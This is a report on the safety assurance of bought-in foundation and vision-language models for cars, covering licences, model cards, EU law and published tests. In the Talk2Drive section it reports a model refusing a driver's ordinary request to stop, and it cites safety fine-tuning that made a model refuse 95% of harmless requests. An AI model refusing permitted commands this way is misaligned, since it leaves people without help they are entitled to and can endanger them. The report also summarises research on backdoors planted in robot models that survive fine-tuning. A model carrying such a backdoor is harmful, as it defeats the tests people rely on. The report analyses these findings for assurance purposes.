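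Incident reports are the hardest item to replace with testing. If twenty companies build on the same backbone and one discovers that it misses people carrying large umbrellas, the other nineteen probably have the same problem, and only the provider is in contact with all twenty.

### Permission to use the model

This evidence is useful to an integrator only if the provider permits the model's use in a vehicle. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, and lists "Operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" as an example. The Llama 3 policy has the same clause.

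This clause clearly covers a car that steers with a network built on Llama 4. It is less clear whether it covers using the model to label road images in a data centre, since nobody is operating a vehicle, but Meta also prohibits assisting in the "planning or development" of the listed activities. A careful integrator would ask for written permission even for labelling. Llama's policy does not determine the terms for newer models such as Muse Glimmer, which Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lists beside Llama, so an integrator has to check those separately.

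A prohibition also weakens the safety case, because an integrator that ignored it would be arguing that the model is fit for a use its provider has ruled out. The integrator could also lose its licence when the model is already in thousands of cars.

Use policies can also affect how a model behaves. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), many developers state that they use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make outputs that violate their policies less likely. Such training may explain refusals like the one in the York group's tests, where a model would not stop the car. Nobody has shown that a particular policy clause caused that refusal, but an integrator has good reason to use the policy to help decide what to test.

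### Closed models reached through an API

A closed model runs on the provider's servers, and an integrator accesses it through an API (application programming interface). The York group tested four such models (GPT 3.5 Turbo, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5) in an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle control.

Large AI companies publish safety reports, usually called system cards, with new models. These concentrate on misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and on general behaviour, such as deception. An integrator can learn from them how a model responds to manipulation, which matters if passengers can talk to the car. The reports do not cover how often the model misreads an instruction such as "pull in after the bus" or how long the slowest one in a thousand answers takes, so the integrator has to measure both itself.

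A car may stay on the road for fifteen years, and a provider is unlikely to keep one model running that long. A "preview" model, like the Gemini version tested in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, may change or disappear much sooner. The paper reports that switching between the four models took only slight changes to the program, but the safety case would need more work because each model is a different component with its own errors.

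The York group distinguishes upstream problems, which arise when the provider trains the model, from downstream problems, which arise when someone puts it in a particular vehicle. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) apply the same distinction to safety-critical uses of closed models in general, and warn that the complexity of these models can exceed the limits of established assurance methods. The distinction is also a practical way to divide the table above. The origin of the data is upstream, and the integrator cannot discover it by working on the car, while delay is mostly downstream and the integrator can measure it without help.

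### NVIDIA's Alpamayo

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the best public example of what a willing supplier provides, because NVIDIA offers them to car makers and licenses them for commercial use. Each comes with a model card, a short document describing the model's purpose, data and tests. *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) is the card for the largest model, and *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) is the card for its predecessor.

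| Evidence | What the cards provide | What an integrator still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Alpamayo 2 Super: about 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million written explanations. Alpamayo 1.5: the names of 17 public datasets | The private videos, and a breakdown by country, weather or type of road user |
| Intended use and limits | Developing autonomous vehicles, with the tested camera set-ups | Speeds, weather and places for which the model is suitable |
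| Test results | Scores on several driving benchmarks | The private test data |
| Known failure modes | Links to separate subcards on bias, safety and explainability | A list of known errors in the main card |
| Versions and changes | A release date and a card for each model | A commitment to notify users of changes |
| Incident reports | Addresses for reporting bugs, risks and security problems | Reports from other users in the card |
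| Access for assessment | Downloadable parameters and source code | The complete training data and records |

The model card's information on training data helps an integrator interpret reported scores and plan its own tests. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on 17 datasets, including LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, and the card also reports a LingoQA test score of 74.2. The overlap may be harmless, because benchmark designers usually keep training and test questions apart. But the integrator should confirm that separation, and it should not treat the score as a test on unfamiliar material. It can also keep all 17 datasets out of its own tests.

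Developers can inspect only a small sample of the kind of driving NVIDIA used. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact page on Alpamayo, describes a public dataset of 1,700 hours from 25 countries. This dataset is separate from the private collection and about 1.5% of its size. Its licence expires 12 months after the first download, so an integrator that based part of its safety case on those recordings might have no right to repeat its tests when it updates the model two years later.

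The test scores show why an integrator needs the conditions as well as the numbers. NVIDIA has published two sets of results for Alpamayo 1.5:

| Source | Simulated driving score (higher is better) | Path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 model card | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 1.11 metres |
| NVIDIA's fact page | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 0.916 metres |

The path error is the average distance between the best of six predicted paths and the path the car took. Different test sets may explain the difference in path error, since the card's test used 937 difficult samples and the fact page lists 1,434 for the newer model's test. The difference in driving scores is harder to explain because the tests were almost the same size, with 910 and 913 scenarios. NVIDIA may have changed the simulator or the scoring. On the fact page, NVIDIA attributes the figures 910 and 937 to a third party's article, although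 both appear on its own cards for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5.

The Alpamayo 1.5 card also contains an unfinished editing note, "TODO: update the number when have 10B model". The note sits beside a 35% reduction in cars leaving the road and a 25% reduction in close encounters. NVIDIA had reported the same gains for Alpamayo-R1, so these may well be the older model's results. The first model's card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), gives 700,000 written explanations in its data, but the fact page gives 3 million for the same model.

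This means that an integrator cannot copy a figure from a model card into a safety case without rerunning the test, but it doesn't suggest that the models are unsafe. The open parameters and NVIDIA's public simulator let the integrator rerun it, which is an advantage over a closed model.

Names don't reliably identify versions either. Alpamayo-R1 became Alpamayo 1 and then Alpamayo 1 Nano, but the download page kept the original name. NVIDIA notes that the family went through three generations in eight months, with changes to its size, licence and backbone. An integrator should record a checksum, a number computed from the model file, so it can prove which parameters it tested.

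The licence, the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1, leaves the risk with the integrator. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) reproduces the full text. The licence permits any use free of charge and requires only that people who pass the model on keep the licence and notices. The provider supplies the materials "as is", does not warrant that they are accurate or free of hidden defects, and accepts no liability. Users are "solely responsible" for any due diligence. The materials include documentation, so the exclusion probably covers the model card too. An integrator that cites the card as evidence would then be relying on a document whose accuracy the provider does not guarantee.

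### Halos and the certificates

NVIDIA's main safety offer to car makers is Halos, a collection of hardware, software, tools and inspections. According to NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Halos pairs the Alpamayo model with independent safety checks. Halos is a separate product, so a company that downloads only Alpamayo does not get those checks.

*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) describes how NVIDIA thinks a developer should produce evidence for a safety case under ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and the older standards. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 20,000 hours, the developer needs about 60,000 hours without one, on the mix of roads that customers will use. The developer also has to measure the precision (how many of the labels are right) and recall (how many of the things that needed a label got one)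 of any automatic labelling tool, and include both in the safety argument.

NVIDIA's published figures for Alpamayo 2 Super as a labelling tool do not meet that demand. The NVIDIA fact page gives an "intersection over union" of 61.91% for labels of speeding up and slowing down. In its usual form this is the number of correct labels divided by all labels that either the model or the reference contains, which ties it to precision P and recall R as follows:

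1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1

A value of 0.62 could describe a tool that never reports a false braking event but misses 38% of real ones, or a tool that finds every braking event but is wrong in 38% of its labels. A developer that trains a small driving model on these labels would worry much more about the missed braking. It has to check a sample by hand to find out which case applies.

Halos also includes an inspection lab accredited by ANAB, the accreditation body of the American National Standards Institute. The scope of the accreditation includes ISO/PAS 8800, with conformity to be verified "by review of documentation" (ANAB, 2025). ANAB (2026) announced the lab's place in its new programme for physical AI and described the accreditation as independent verification of the lab's competence and impartiality.

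But the inspections mainly check the partners' work, whereas an integrator needs a check of the supplier's. NVIDIA explains that its experts mainly verify whether partners have integrated Halos elements correctly. The resulting report can support a later certification of the car, but it does not give the car maker an independent judgement of how NVIDIA trained Alpamayo. The nearest thing to that is an assessment by the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which Topan and colleagues report. It assessed plans, namely the safety management planning and test strategy for NVIDIA's own Level 4 system.

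Other certificates under ISO/PAS 8800 have similar limits. SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) announced the first for a car maker, which covers the processes of Geely, a Chinese company. TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first certificate in August, for the management processes of the research centre at Dongfeng, another Chinese car maker. A process certificate is some evidence that a company works carefully, but the company may still know little about the backbone it builds on.

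The chip design company Synopsys claims the first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate for a product. Cox (2026), in *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems*, links the certificate to secure real-time communication in cars, which is very different from the behaviour of a pretrained driving model. Product certificates for such models may take longer, partly because assessors have little to measure them against. TÜV Rheinland writes that the standard's requirements "are not always clearly defined", though it sells training and audits and so has a commercial interest in the standard seeming difficult.

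### What EU law adds

Article 53 of the EU AI Act of 2024 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which roughly means foundation models. They must give companies that intend to build a model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and must keep that information up to date.

An annex sets the minimum, which includes the intended tasks, the kinds of system the model can go into, the acceptable use policy, the architecture, the input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data. This covers the first two rows of the integrator's list fairly well. The minimum does not include a list of known errors or test results, though the provider must record test results for the authorities. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to customers. The provider may also protect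 its trade secrets, so its description of the training data can be as short as a paragraph.

The Act exempts providers of free and open models from this documentation duty, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The licence has to allow use, modification and redistribution, and the provider has to publish the parameters, the architecture and information on usage. Alpamayo would probably qualify, if it counts as a general-purpose model. NVIDIA would then need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Llama is a more doubtful case, because Meta restricts who may use it and for what. Car makers may therefore have the weakest legal right to documentation for the models they can most freely install.

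An integrator that fine-tunes a model does not usually take over the provider's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that it does so only when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

Article 25 goes further for high-risk AI systems. It requires the system's maker and the supplier of a component to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. This agreement resembles the supplier agreement in ISO 26262, but it is required by law. The exemption for free and open components does not cover general-purpose models, so even the provider of an open model would have to sign.

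Type-approved cars, however, fall almost entirely outside these high-risk rules. Article 2 leaves AI safety components in such vehicles to the EU's own vehicle legislation, and the Act only requires the Commission to take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, but not the supply-chain duties of Article 25, which are in a different part of the Act. The National Law Review reported that the amendments of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, but the delay matters little here because car makers cannot invoke Article 25 directly.

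*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* considers whether companies that deploy a closed model will face high-risk obligations under the EU AI Act without access to the model's internals. For now, makers of type-approved cars are excluded from most of those obligations, but the exclusion also denies them a legal claim to that access. They can still rely on Article 53, because its duty applies to the model regardless of the product that contains it.

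### Who should supply the evidence

Car makers have lost control over how learned components are developed, so they want the provider's records instead. A provider can also describe its data once for every customer. Without that description, each integrator would have to try to work out what the data contained by testing the model, which repeats the same work and still misses things.

Providers answer that they cannot foresee every use. In the Alpamayo 2 Super model card, NVIDIA asks developers to ensure the model meets their industry's requirements and "addresses unforeseen product misuse". One company may use the model to label images, while another uses it as a teacher model for a robotaxi, with speeds and cameras unknown to NVIDIA. Many providers also earn nothing from a download, and a written safety claim could expose them to lawsuits. If the law required providers of open models to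 supply full safety evidence, some would probably prohibit use in vehicles, as Meta has done.

A provider that cannot foresee how its model will be used cannot document how the model will perform in a particular car, but it can still report what the training data contained, which tests it ran and which errors it saw. Operating system suppliers don't know the car either, and they still document their assumptions and test results. Secrecy is a better objection to disclosure, because NVIDIA's 115,000 hours of driving data, for example, are a commercial asset, and a detailed description would help its competitors.

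An independent assessor could reduce that problem by inspecting the records in confidence and reporting only its findings. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* offers third-party assessments of AI-based products under an outline called UL 3115, which covers data handling, risk management and robustness. The assessment depends on the product's intended use, so a model provider would first have to commit to one, such as detecting pedestrians by day from a car's front camera. The assessed company remains responsible for design and operation.

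What suppliers hand over will probably depend more on the customer's bargaining power than on what they should provide in principle. Mercedes-Benz can require data records and notice of changes in its contract with NVIDIA. A small shuttle company that downloads the same family of models for free can only test the model it gets or choose a smaller one whose training it can document itself.

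## What do tests show when off-the-shelf models are put in vehicles?

In published tests, off-the-shelf models took seconds to act on a spoken command, refused a request to stop, and answered questions about road scenes while barely using the image. Fine-tuning fixed some of these weaknesses and caused others. Most of the experiments used small open models, simulators or a laptop, so an integrator can learn from them which failures to look for, but not how often a production car would fail.

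### Spoken commands through a language model

Feakins, Habli, Littler and Palin tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program, in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (June 2026). Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribes what the driver says. A language model reads the transcript and a prompt describing the situation, then picks one of several prepared scripts, such as "stop" or "change lane left", to operate the vehicle.

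The researchers spoke the same 30 commands to each of four models, with ten commands for each of three settings: motorways, intersections and parking. They used a laptop with a noise-cancelling microphone, which makes speech recognition easier than it would be in a moving car. They recorded the delay from speech to script and compared each chosen script with the one a simple keyword rule would pick.

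| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance covered in the longest delay at 50 km/h | Agreement with the keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105 s | 1.5 km | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

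A three-second delay matters a great deal when the car has to stop or steer, but hardly at all when it has to choose a parking space for a driver who says "I want to leave easily after the event." Whisper alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, which was most of the delay with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a faster language model would barely shorten that delay.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview is a reasoning model, which means it works through intermediate steps before answering. The researchers also tried Gemini 3 Pro Preview, another reasoning model, but abandoned it because it was so slow. They conclude that such models are "entirely unsuitable for automotive contexts", which goes further than the evidence. Alpamayo-R1 also writes out some reasoning, yet by NVIDIA's figures it produces a decision in about a tenth of a second. The delay more likely comes from the model's size, the length of its reasoning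 and the connection to the provider's servers.

The agreement figures don't measure accuracy, because the keyword rule also makes mistakes. For "Please speed up", the rule chose a lane change to the left. All four models chose it too, and got credit for an action the driver had not requested. For "Slow down and move to the right lane", GPT-5.2 only adjusted the speed, which counted against it even though it had carried out the safer half of the command. The best and worst models also differ by only four commands. With 30 trials, the 95% range is about 52% to 83% for GPT-5.2 and 39% to 73% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the ranking could be due to chance.

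The language models chose actions even when Whisper failed to transcribe the command correctly. In Claude's run, Whisper returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude chose a lane change to the left. In GPT-5.2's run, Whisper turned a parking request into a sentence in Welsh, and the model still chose a script. Gemini received only "you" instead of "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" and chose to stop, which happened to be right. The models probably chose whatever suited the scenario in the prompt. An integrator can prevent some of these failures with ordinary code that rejects empty or garbled transcripts before they reach the language model.

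The most serious failure was the refusal described earlier. At an intersection, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Stop here please" with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models stopped, and so did the keyword rule. A rule that handles the word "stop" without calling the model would therefore have prevented this failure, but it would miss "pull over, I feel sick", the kind of request a language model is meant to understand.

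### The safety argument and its gaps

The researchers then wrote a safety argument for a feature of this kind. It starts from a claim about the feature in a particular vehicle and use, and narrows to one hazardous event, steering too late. From there it splits into branches for the two causes the researchers considered, a misaligned model and a model that is too slow. The argument draws on ISO/PAS 8800's short text on value alignment for the first cause and on ISO 21448 for the second.

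The misalignment branch has three controls: choosing a suitable model, evaluating it, and adding guardrails. Choosing a model requires evidence about its behaviour both in general and in the car. The researchers marked two goals in this branch as incomplete. The first concerns evaluation and fine-tuning. The models made consistent errors in choosing scripts, so a company would have to fine-tune a model for its car before claiming that the model is safe. The second concerns the safety monitor, because nobody has worked out how it would operate. To catch a wrong script, the monitor would have to know what the driver meant, which is what the language model was supposed to work out.

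The latency branch relies on computing hardware, the choice of a fast model, and continuous testing and monitoring. It is also incomplete, because most of the measured delays were too long for steering. An integrator could reuse this branch for a smaller model that runs in the car.

The evidence fits the hazard only loosely, because the model refused a request to stop, which is a different event from late steering and would need its own branch. The researchers also name hazards they left out, including invented facts, malicious instructions hidden in the input, and a tendency to agree with the user.

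They present the test as proof that these failures can happen, and make no claim about how often they do. Thirty commands are too few to estimate a failure rate, and each model received a fresh recording, so the transcripts were not all the same. Newer models have since replaced all four. They may well answer faster and refuse less often, but an integrator would have to repeat the test to find out.

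### Answering without looking

Vision-language models often answer questions about a road scene they cannot see, much as a language model can choose a lane change from an empty transcript. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models about driving scenes, using clean images, images with 15 kinds of damage such as fog, water splashes and lost frames, and a completely black image. Another language model graded the answers. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o scored about 95% as high with the black image as with clean ones.

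On multiple-choice questions about how an object in the scene was moving, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with the image and 59.5% without it. Human participants scored 93.3% with the image. But some models clearly did use the image. Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters, for example, fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without it.

Models can do well on driving tests by guessing. In the dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, 78.6% of the answers about the car's next move were "going straight", so a model could score well by always giving that answer. They rebalanced the answers, but the questions still named the camera and the object's position in the picture, which strongly hints at where the object is heading. When the question mentioned the damage to the image, some models answered that they could not tell. The integrator can therefore have ordinary software detect a blocked camera and tell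 the model.

Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested newer models with a better design. They asked each question twice, once with the camera views needed to answer it and once with some of those views missing, when the right response was to abstain. Five models answered between 30% and 71% of the questions whose evidence was missing. Questions about motion can require more than one image, since a single photograph may show a van clearly without showing whether it is moving. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of motion questions correctly when it had the necessary images, but it both answered correctly and abstained once those images were removed in only 1% of cases.

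Fine-tuning reduced this weakness. Nguyen and colleagues trained two of the models on about 13,000 such pairs, and the share of unsupported answers fell from 30% to 0.4% for Gemma-4-12B and from 51% to 1.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy with full evidence also rose to more than 80%. The training and test scenes were different, but both came from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. An integrator whose cars have other cameras or drive in other countries would have to check whether the improvement holds under those conditions.

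Another way to test whether a model's answers depend on the image is to change the scene. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear-weather photographs and repeated the same yes-or-no questions about driving. Across six open models, the answer changed in an average of 29% of image pairs, from 13% for Moondream 2B to 39% for PaliGemma 3B. The average is hard to judge by itself, because some answers should stay the same in fog. Moondream's accuracy is more worrying. It was right on only 37% of questions about clear daytime scenes, where it tended to say yes to precautions that the weather did not require.

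The same six models had trouble with the word "not". Five of them scored between 37% and 52% on negated questions about weather, where guessing would give about 50%. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, scored 73%. An integrator that lets passengers talk to the car should therefore test "don't overtake" separately from "overtake".

These experiments measured answers to questions. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested driving itself. They used Impromptu-VLA, a driving model that its developers built on Qwen2.5-VL. It receives a front camera image plus text giving the car's state and its movements over the last three seconds. The researchers removed the image and measured the results in two ways:

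| Test | With the image | Without the image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the path that the real car took, over three seconds | 0.311 m | 0.333 m | 7.1% worse |
| Safety score in a simulator where the car's actions have consequences | 1.555 | 1.328 | 14.6% worse |
| Share of simulated scenarios with a collision | 76.6% | 79.3% | 2.7 points worse |

Removing the camera image increased the error in the predicted path by only about two centimetres, because a car's recent motion is a good guide to its next three seconds. NVIDIA's path errors for Alpamayo are similar measurements, so they are weak evidence that a model uses what the camera shows. The simulator is a better test. In one scenario, the model slowed down for a stationary vehicle in its way when it had the image, but drove on without it.

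However, the model collided in more than three quarters of the scenarios even with its camera working, so its performance had little room to get worse. Some of the variation also looks like noise, since scrambling the image in large blocks improved the safety score by 8%. He et al. tested only one model and say others might behave differently.

Text can also override the images. In *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers gave driving vision-language models a wrong figure for the car's own speed, and the models relied on it so heavily that they scored below random guessing. If a model copies the speed sensor's value, its camera input provides no independent check on a faulty sensor.

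By contrast, *DriveAction* (2025) reports worked examples in which GPT-4.1 needed the supplied visual and language information to choose the right driving action. These are selected cases with one model, so they show that such a model can use the information but not that it does so reliably.

### What fine-tuning removes and what it leaves

Integrators usually choose a pretrained model for its broad knowledge, and fine-tuning can destroy some of it. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in driving models with a benchmark built from 180,000 scenes, and found that existing fine-tuning methods caused significant loss. The paper's own method leaves the base parameters unchanged and sends each scene to a suitable add-on module. Mao, Wang and colleagues report that it limits the loss and improves driving performance, so integrators who check for the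 loss can probably avoid it.

The usual training figures may not reveal problems that fine-tuning introduces. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open robot model, for a robot arm. They followed the model's standard procedure, which includes no check on separate data during training. Accuracy on the training data quickly reached 100%, but the model then behaved differently on simple examples it had passed before and responded little to what was in the image. Running the same general scenes before and after fine-tuning would reveal such a change.

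Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour too. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with harmless training data, and *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends the finding to models that also take images. But fine-tuning can also restore safety behaviour. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model refused 78.0% of a set of harmful requests when asked to answer a question, but only 9.7% when asked to locate something in the image. Further training raised both figures above 92%.

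The difference between 78.0% and 9.7% matters for vehicles because a driving model outputs boxes or paths more often than sentences. A provider's tests of a model's chat behaviour may therefore give little information about how the model will behave in a car.

The same paper also cites an experiment in which one method of safety fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0%. A car maker that trains its model to reject dangerous commands could cause more refusals like the one in the Talk2Drive test, so it needs to test ordinary commands as thoroughly as dangerous ones.

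Other faults survive fine-tuning. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed that a fault deliberately planted in a robot model before its release still worked after users had fine-tuned the model on clean data, with success rates of 91.0% in simulation and 79.8% on a real robot arm. The altered model performed normal tasks almost as well as a clean one, so ordinary tests would probably not reveal the fault. An integrator therefore cannot rely on fine-tuning to remove faults from a model from an unknown source. An accidental flaw might be easier to remove because it was not designed to survive fine-tuning.

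### Rain, glare and hidden pedestrians

A pretrained detector can also do well in ordinary scenes and fail in difficult ones without warning. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) put YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, into a simulated car. They required it to report every pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames. It met this requirement in 99 of 100 normal scenes. In 100 scenes with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians, it failed in 31, each time without warning. In one scene, glare made it miss a pedestrian it had just detected, for 12 frames in a row.

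Yang and Wang do not say how much rain or glare the detector's training data contained. The failures may come from gaps in those data, the difficulty of the scenes, or the artificial look of a simulator.

The researchers also built a small monitor that checks the detector's output against the requirement while the car is driving. It caught 29 of the 31 failures and raised no false alarms in the normal scenes. With so few failures, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%. In both missed cases, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the requirement had no rule against that. The monitor uses only the detector's output, so it would probably also miss a pedestrian the detector never reported. A second sensor, such as radar, would help in that case.

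### Evidence that pretraining helps

Some evidence suggests that training on broad data prepares a model for rare events. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of internet data, performed well in unusual cases. In their own tests, damaged images lowered human accuracy considerably but barely changed the scores of most models. The black-image test shows that this stability came partly from guessing, although GPT-4o did correctly identify a bus and a pedestrian in a dark scene.

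The fine-tuning results of Nguyen and colleagues are better evidence. The team adjusted only a small number of added parameters, and about 13,000 pairs were enough to teach two models when to abstain. A network trained from scratch would be very unlikely to learn this from so few examples. GPT-5.5 beat Alpamayo 2 Super on NVIDIA's own benchmark, which also suggests that general training teaches something useful about driving.

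A pretrained model can help train a driving program without being in the car. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a vision-language model helped score a driving program's behaviour during training. The program completed 57% of its test routes, against 30% to 43% for versions with one part of the method removed. The researchers trained each reduced version only once, and chance can change such results considerably. They removed parts such as the front camera view but did not replace the pretrained model with an untrained one, so the tests did not isolate the effect of pretraining.

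None of these experiments isolates the effect of pretraining. A developer could isolate it by training the same network on the same driving data twice, once from pretrained parameters and once from random ones, and comparing the two on rare events. An integrator can do this with a small vision backbone. For a model with billions of parameters, training from random parameters would probably require far more driving data than any car maker has, so the integrator would have to compare the large model with the best small one it can train itself.

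## How would a safety argument for a bought-in vision-language model run?

Suppose a car maker sells a driver-assistance function for city streets. The car stays in its lane, keeps its distance and obeys traffic lights at up to 50 kilometres per hour, while the driver watches and remains responsible. The car maker has bought a vision-language model and fine-tuned it to recognise people directing traffic, such as a police officer at a junction. The car, the companies and their figures are invented.

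### The hazard and the requirement

The hazard is that the model misses an officer holding back the car's lane at a green light, and the car drives into crossing traffic. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) describes real failures of automated vehicles in similar scenes where they need human guidance, such as a junction blocked by emergency crews.

The operational design domain is paved streets in one country, by day or under street lighting, without snow or dense fog. The car maker includes untrained people who direct traffic, such as a passer-by waving cars around a crash, rather than trying to exclude them, because no map can show where the next crash will happen.

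The model reports only whether somebody is directing traffic in this lane. If so, the car brakes towards the stop line and the driver takes over. The car maker leaves interpreting the gesture to the driver because models are poor at it. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) tested five models on six hand gestures in eight settings, including a construction site and a road with moving traffic. GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right safety response only 53.3% of the time. Telling the models the correct gesture in words raised their scores by at most 3.2 points, so the difficulty lay in working out what the gesture meant in that setting. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

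Braking at 3 metres per second squared from 50 kilometres per hour takes 32 metres, and a one-second delay adds 14. An encounter therefore counts as a miss unless the model has answered yes at least 50 metres before the stop line.

The car maker allows the model to miss at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with a person directing traffic. It estimates that a car has one such encounter every 500 kilometres, that the driver corrects 99 of 100 misses, and that crossing traffic is in the way one time in ten. The allowed miss rate then gives one collision per million encounters, or one per 500 million kilometres. The estimate for the driver is the least certain, because people may pay less attention as the function gets better. If nobody supervised the car, the model could miss only 1 in 100,000 for the same risk.

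A model that always answered yes would never miss anybody, so the car maker also needs a limit on false alarms. LLaVA-NeXT, another model that Kim and colleagues tested, caught 99.4% of the cases that called for an immediate stop, but only 16.7% of its stop answers were right. The car maker allows one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres. About 3,000 kilometres without a false alarm would support that limit with 95% confidence.

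### How many encounters the test needs

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The car maker needs an n so large that a model at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would pass by luck only 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

A limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters would take about 29,956 encounters without a miss to demonstrate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives a close approximation, n ≥ −ln(α)/p, where n is the number of encounters, p is the limit and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, a single miss raises the requirement from 2,995 encounters to about 4,740. Even a model ten times better than that limit has a 26% chance of missing at least one person in 2,995 encounters, so the car maker should plan for the larger number.

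At one encounter per 500 kilometres, 2,995 encounters take about 1.5 million kilometres of ordinary driving. That is expensive but far more practical than proving a whole vehicle safe by driving it, which *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated would take millions or even billions of miles. The car maker can collect encounters faster by sending recording crews to roadworks, school crossings and football matches, but the mix of encounters then has to match what customers will meet, or the result won't apply to their driving.

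The encounters also have to be independent. Eighty frames of the same officer count as one encounter. Kim and colleagues had 4,800 test items but only 48 separately decided labels, because each set of 100 images of one gesture in one setting shared a label. They therefore calculated their margins of error from the 48 groups. If the car maker records ten encounters at each of 300 sites, and the model always succeeds or fails on a whole site, the 3,000 encounters give only 300 independent results. With no misses, these support a limit on the miss rate of only about 1 in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that failures in a row call for more testing than the same number of scattered failures.

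The car maker also wants to save money by using public videos of traffic police. It estimates that 20% of its test items may have been in the pretraining data, but cannot tell which. If the model has memorised those items, they don't count as evidence, so the car maker needs 2,995/0.8, or about 3,744, items to have 2,995 that count. It could avoid needing the extra items by making its own recordings after the provider finished training.

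The labels have to be more accurate than the model. If the labellers overlook one officer in 200, the test cannot verify that the model misses no more than 1 in 1,000. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, found that captions written by licensed drivers led to the correct gesture class, out of nine, only 72% of the time. The best of three models reached 52%. The clips were eight frames long, which made the task harder. A yes-or-no label is easier, and the recording crew can note on the spot who was directing traffic.

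### The argument, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages. Each stage has an argument pattern, a template that the company fills in with its own claims and evidence. The paper lists ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. Its example is the stop-sign detector that Hawkins also used for BSI.

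AMLAS is designed mainly for conventional networks trained on labelled examples, not for generative models such as language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, which the provider may also have used. The car maker allows its model to answer only yes or no, which brings it closer to the networks AMLAS was designed for. But AMLAS still assumes that somebody can give an account of the training data, and here only the provider can.

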